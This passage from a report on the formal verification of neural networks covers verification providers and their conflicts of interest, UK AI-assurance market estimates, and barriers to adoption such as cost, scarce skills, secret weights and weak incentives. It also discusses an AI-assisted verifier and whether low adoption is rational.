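| Public laboratory | Moderate to high, but lower in a joint project | Usually a confidentiality or research agreement | Often limited |

A client can buy verification without revealing its model's weights. Numalis offers *Saimple, Static Analyzer* as a hosted service or for installation on the client's own computers. Local installation protects the weights, but an outside assessor then needs a way to confirm that the client ran the approved tool on the right file. The assessor could watch the run or repeat part of it on site.

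A provider that repairs a network by retraining it has a conflict of interest when verifying it, because it has a reason to want the next proof to succeed. Safe Intelligence, for example, sells both verification and robustification. Buying both from one supplier is efficient during development, but a high-risk client should use a separate checker for the final proof.

Liability also depends on what the provider can afford to pay. A firm with about 20 staff could not cover the cost of a serious aircraft accident, even if its contract made it responsible. The client should check the provider's insurance and expect to remain answerable for its own product.

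Accredited certification is the least developed option. In September 2025 the UK government was still considering three ways to assure the quality of AI assurance providers, including certification, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names BCS, the British computing institute, as the lead on making AI assurance a profession. Numalis lists a project to develop a framework for notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products under the EU AI Act. General accreditation would not by itself show that an assessor can spot an unsound verifier or a badly written property.

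### What the market figures cover

The UK government's estimates cover AI assurance as a whole. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* estimates that the sector could reach £6.53 billion a year by 2035 if it keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years. This figure is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), gives a figure of up to £18.8 billion if the sector overcomes the barriers to wider adoption.

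These figures give almost no information about demand for formal verification. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* defines assurance broadly, as tools and techniques to "measure, evaluate, communicate and mitigate" the risks of AI. Neither total separates proofs from audits or ordinary testing, so both forecasts could come true without anyone buying a proof. The funding rounds of Safe Intelligence and Numalis add up to less than £10 million. That is investment rather than annual output, so it does not give a market share, but it suggests that the specialist part of the sector is small.

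## What holds back adoption: cost, skills, access and incentives

Few companies commission proofs even for ordinary software, where the methods have worked for decades, so the technical limits on verifying neural networks can't fully explain the low demand. Proofs also cost money, require rare skills and access to secret models, and often bring the buyer little reward.

### What users of software verification report

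Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people about deductive verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. The interviewees came from 17 institutions, nearly all in Europe and America. Fourteen were students, 13 were senior researchers, and only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers, but 27 of the interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners. The analysis excludes one interviewee who lacked relevant experience, so the following counts are out of 29.

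Nineteen interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and 15 had trouble explaining their work to people outside the field. Sixteen mentioned the speed of automated tools, mostly to complain about it. Ten mentioned the balance of costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". When asked where verification is worth using, 22 said critical software, and 11 said it depends on having well-defined requirements.

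Brugger and colleagues concluded from the interviews that projects do better when they concentrate on the most critical components, start verification early, have mature tools, and fit verification into the way engineers already work. Concentrating on critical components partly addresses the complaint about cost. Starting early is harder, because early code changes often and each change can break a proof. Several interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing.

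The counts show how many interviewees raised a point, not how many would agree with it. Seventeen of the 30 help develop tools they use, and the interviewers are verification researchers, so the findings may be too favourable. Brugger and colleagues also invited people because they had experience of applying verification. The study did not seek out companies that had considered the method and decided against it, though they could explain low adoption better than most of this sample.

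Earlier surveys have a similar weakness. *The expert survey on formal method* (Garavel, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 prominent experts, and Brugger and colleagues note that the main obstacles were much the same: expertise, usability and speed. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2019) surveyed professionals in Europe and North America, and repeated an older criticism that many software researchers "advocate rather than investigate". The agreement between these studies makes the list of barriers believable but doesn't show which barrier matters most to a buyer.

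### How far the findings apply to neural networks

The interviews were about programs that people wrote. Brugger and colleagues identified five barriers, which carry over to neural networks to different degrees:

| Barrier for ordinary software | Small control network | Large vision or language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs often exceed benefits | Depends mainly on the hazard | Usually true, because many proofs never finish |
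| Specifications and annotations take effort | Specification only | Often nobody can write the specification |
| Proofs need expertise and a different mindset | Less than for software | More, because tools need tuning and networks need retraining |
| Automated tools are hard to understand and steer | Often eased by a useful bound or counterexample | Bounds may be too loose to guide anyone |
| Proofs need maintenance | Rerun the verifier | Rerun the verifier, possibly at great cost |

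Annotations are hints a person adds to a program, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. Network verifiers don't need them, because they compute their own bounds for every layer. This removes much of the skilled work the interviewees described.

Maintenance also differs between software and neural networks. Twelve interviewees said keeping proofs up to date was a problem, and eight complained of proofs that break after a slight change. A person often has to repair a software proof, whereas a developer who retrains a network only has to run the verifier again. Someone has to investigate only if a property now fails or becomes undecided.

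The finding about requirements probably transfers best to machine learning. Of 29 people, 11 said that even conventional software needs well-defined requirements before verification makes sense. That condition is much harder to meet for a camera-based neural network with no definition of a pedestrian.

### Computing is often the smaller bill

In the tests of certified training described earlier, 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 832 machine-hours in total. Cloud prices vary by region and contract, so the table uses assumed costs of $3 an hour for a machine with one mid-range GPU and $1,000 a day for an employer to have an experienced engineer.

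| Item | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu benchmark, one tool | At most 6 hours | $18 |
| Both tracks of the 2026 competition, one tool | At most 147.5 hours | $440 |
| The 2,994 timeouts | 832 hours | $2,500 |
| All 60,000 properties, if each had used its full time | 16,667 hours | $50,000 |
| Two engineers agreeing on properties for two weeks | 20 working days | $20,000 |

On these assumptions, the timeouts cost as much as two and a half days of one engineer's time. For a small controller, computing is much cheaper relative to labour. Even if the true machine price were ten times higher, a run the size of the ACAS Xu benchmark would cost $180, far less than a day of labour.

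The machine-hours in this comparison follow from the number of timeouts, but both prices are assumptions and the two weeks are a guess. The vancomycin study, for example, does not report labour hours, and without such records nobody can reliably estimate the ratio of labour to computing. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to install a tool and adapt it to a network, which would make labour's share even larger.

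For image classifiers, by contrast, computing can cost more than writing the requirements. A single formula, applied to 10,000 photographs for each of six networks, produced all 60,000 properties. Writing that formula would take little time, but checking the properties could cost up to $50,000 in computing. A provider should therefore ask how many properties each written requirement produces before estimating the price.

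Extra money also stops helping quite suddenly. If a proof takes one hour and costs $3, adding 20 units that the verifier has to split in every case could multiply the work by 2²⁰, to about a million hours and $3 million. So most clients will either find computing a modest expense or have reason to change the network.

The modest expense burdens academic groups more than manufacturers. Ladner and colleagues say the cost of running every competition entry on rented machines is high. They have published their evaluation software so that teams can test tools on their own servers, and they may stop renting machines.

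*Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay from Galois, a company that sells formal-methods work, begins by distinguishing difficult problems from "merely expensive" ones. As its title indicates, the difficult problem is the lack of specifications. A client can rent more machines within an hour, but they won't supply an agreed definition of safe behaviour.

### Too few specialists

The 13 entries in the 2026 competition list only 34 different people as team members. Commercial providers and industrial laboratories employ others, but the figure suggests that few people build these tools. Someone who can build a verifier may know nothing about hoists or antibiotics, and a client's engineers may never have written a formal property.

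Training would help on both sides. Brugger and colleagues recommend practical courses on complete systems and advise new users to work with the developers of the tools they choose. Nine of their interviewees said verification requires a different way of thinking from programming. For a client with one network to verify, hiring a provider for a few weeks is probably cheaper than training a permanent team. A company that retrains many networks a year has a better reason to build its own team.

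Better software can replace some expertise. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, settled 78% of the instances in the regular track. But many of its answers were penalised, and an inexperienced user would not know how to interpret them.

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists skills as one of four problems in the wider market, along with the quality of assurance, access to information and a lack of innovation. The government proposed an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need. BCS has since taken the lead on the professional side of this work.

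A general standard for the profession is at best a start for formal verification, because an assessor could meet it without being able to read a VNN-LIB file. A skills framework would help buyers of proofs more if it tested whether assessors can write a property, find what it leaves out, and recognise an unsound result.

### Secret weights and frequent releases

A network's weights may be a company's most valuable asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and a developer may worry that an outsider could use them to search for attacks. Running the verifier on the client's premises protects the weights but limits who can repeat the verification.

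In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification among the subjects.

Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer have a network verified without revealing its weights. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. A provider could run its verifier there on encrypted weights, though both sides would have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of secret data prove the result of a calculation on it without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could publish the hash of its network's weights, then show that a checker had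 accepted a proof certificate for the network with that hash. Zero-knowledge methods multiply the computing work, so checking a short certificate this way is more realistic than running a whole verifier.

Frequent releases add labour costs and delays. Suppose a developer retrains a small controller every week, and each proof run takes six hours. A year of runs costs only about $940 at the price above, but if one release in ten fails a property and each failure takes an engineer three days to resolve, the labour costs about $15,600. An outside assessor who must approve every release adds more delay. The developer can reduce both the costs and the delays by updating less often or by keeping the safety-critical network separate from the parts that change.

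### Little reward for a strong proof

Certified training can lower a model's ordinary accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers described earlier. Customers see accuracy every day, but a sales demonstration may never include an input that breaks robustness. A product manager therefore takes a commercial risk by giving up several percentage points of accuracy for a guarantee that few customers understand. The conflict is milder for controllers that can be verified without being specially trained for it.

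Buyers also struggle to tell a strong proof from a weak one. Suppose one provider charges $40,000 to prove three properties tied to a machine's main hazards, and another charges $4,000 for a thousand local robustness proofs unrelated to those hazards. A buyer who compares the number of proofs will choose the second. Economists call this a market for lemons, in which good suppliers can't charge for quality that buyers can't judge, and some stop offering it.

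The seller has little reason to correct the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse chose and paid the provider, a developer could no longer look for one willing to verify the easiest property. The clearinghouse would still need staff who understood the properties being verified, so it would depend on the same small pool of specialists.

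Regulators give developers little incentive to use formal verification, because most accept testing and the developer usually has to pay for a proof on top of the tests. An insurer could offer a lower premium if it had evidence that verified products cause fewer claims, but no such accident data exist for neural networks.

### Does AI remove the labour barrier?

Vibecheck is the best evidence that AI can build a competitive verifier quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes for ReLU units. It also has a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

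Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. The nnenum team, which also included Wehbe and Bak, came eleventh with its older tool.

The result does not show that a beginner could have done the same. Bak had worked on network verification for years, co-wrote the study that found unsafe behaviour in the ACAS Xu prototype, and helps organise the competition. He and Wehbe could recognise a bad design or a suspicious result. Published papers and open-source tools also covered most of the methods they needed.

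A coding agent also needs a quick way to tell whether its work has improved, and the competition supplied one. Developers could run each new version on the many problems from earlier rounds and count how many instances it settled. The benchmark's proposers had already written the properties, so the developers did not have to ask whether each one described a real hazard.

A client starts without those properties. An AI agent can turn "the hoist must slow down near the top" into a formula, suggest ranges and look for gaps. Somebody still has to decide what distance counts as near, and whether a sensor error of 0.05 metres is realistic. If the agent guesses these values, the verifier can still prove the resulting property, and the report will look the same as one based on measurements. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees described turning a person's intent into a specification as the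 bottleneck, and better proof-writing does not remove it.

Vibecheck also saves labour that most clients were not doing, because they could already use α,β-CROWN. A second strong verifier therefore does little to reduce the price of an ordinary job. The saving matters more when a network contains a layer that no tool supports. A specialist with a coding agent might now add support for that layer in days, although the new code would need tests with known answers before anyone relied on it.

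The savings are clearer for ordinary software, as Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries showed. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes add-ons that let AI agents choose and run more than 60 verifiers and interpret the results. Setting up these verifiers used to require expertise in formal methods, so the add-ons also remove an early obstacle for developers without it.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a call from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a separate checker can reject a bad proof. One funded project, Keystone, is building software that serves language models to many users, where a fault could leak one customer's data to another who shares the same GPU. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field,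 ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that coding agents will lower its cost. Both sources concern the infrastructure that runs AI models, where engineers can specify what must not happen much more precisely than they can for a chatbot's answers.

AI therefore removes part of the labour barrier to adoption. It can write and run verification tools and produce proofs about software, and it may soon do most of the routine work of verifying small neural networks. People who understand the product are still needed to decide what to prove and to take responsibility for that decision.

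### Is low adoption rational?

A developer may have good reason not to buy a proof if another safety measure would reduce risk more for the same money. Suppose a machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and its neural network causes a tenth of those accidents. A $50,000 proof about the network could reduce the annual chance by at most one in 10,000. A $5,000 independent limit switch that prevented 90% of all the accidents would reduce it by nine in 10,000, which is at least 90 times as much per dollar.

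The numbers are invented, but real projects face the same choice. Money spent on a proof is not available for better sensors, more varied test data or staff who investigate near misses. Audits can also find problems outside any network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An assessor can ask who may override a failed safety test, which cannot be determined from a theorem about a model's weights.

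Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a principled reason to spend money on something other than verifying the learned component. Classical assurance expects engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would rather trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. On this view, a proof about the guard is worth more than a proof about the network. They acknowledge that some guards also need machine learning, for instance to detect other vehicles, so the approach can't entirely avoid the difficulty of assuring it.

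People who use formal verification share some of these doubts. Thirteen of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees recommended or reported combining it with testing or other methods. One interviewee said formal verification does not make sense for most companies today, except in specific cases.

In their February 2026 systematic literature review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa consider traditional testing insufficient to capture the complex, data-driven behaviour of modern models. That is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't establish that a proof is the best purchase, because a proof of a weak property can leave the same behaviour unexamined.

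The cost argument against formal verification is strongest for large vision and language models, where the available proofs are narrow and may require a less accurate model. It is also strong when a system lacks a cheap, independent safeguard. Once that safeguard is in place, further money may be better spent on verifying the network, especially if the remaining failures are too rare for tests to find.

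A manufacturer may rationally invest less in safety than would be best for society. If an accident would cost $10 million and the manufacturer expects to pay only $2 million of it, the manufacturer will undervalue every safety measure, including proofs. Stronger liability would correct this without requiring manufacturers to use formal verification where another method works better.

For a small controller with a clear hazard, I would expect the case against a proof to weaken first.
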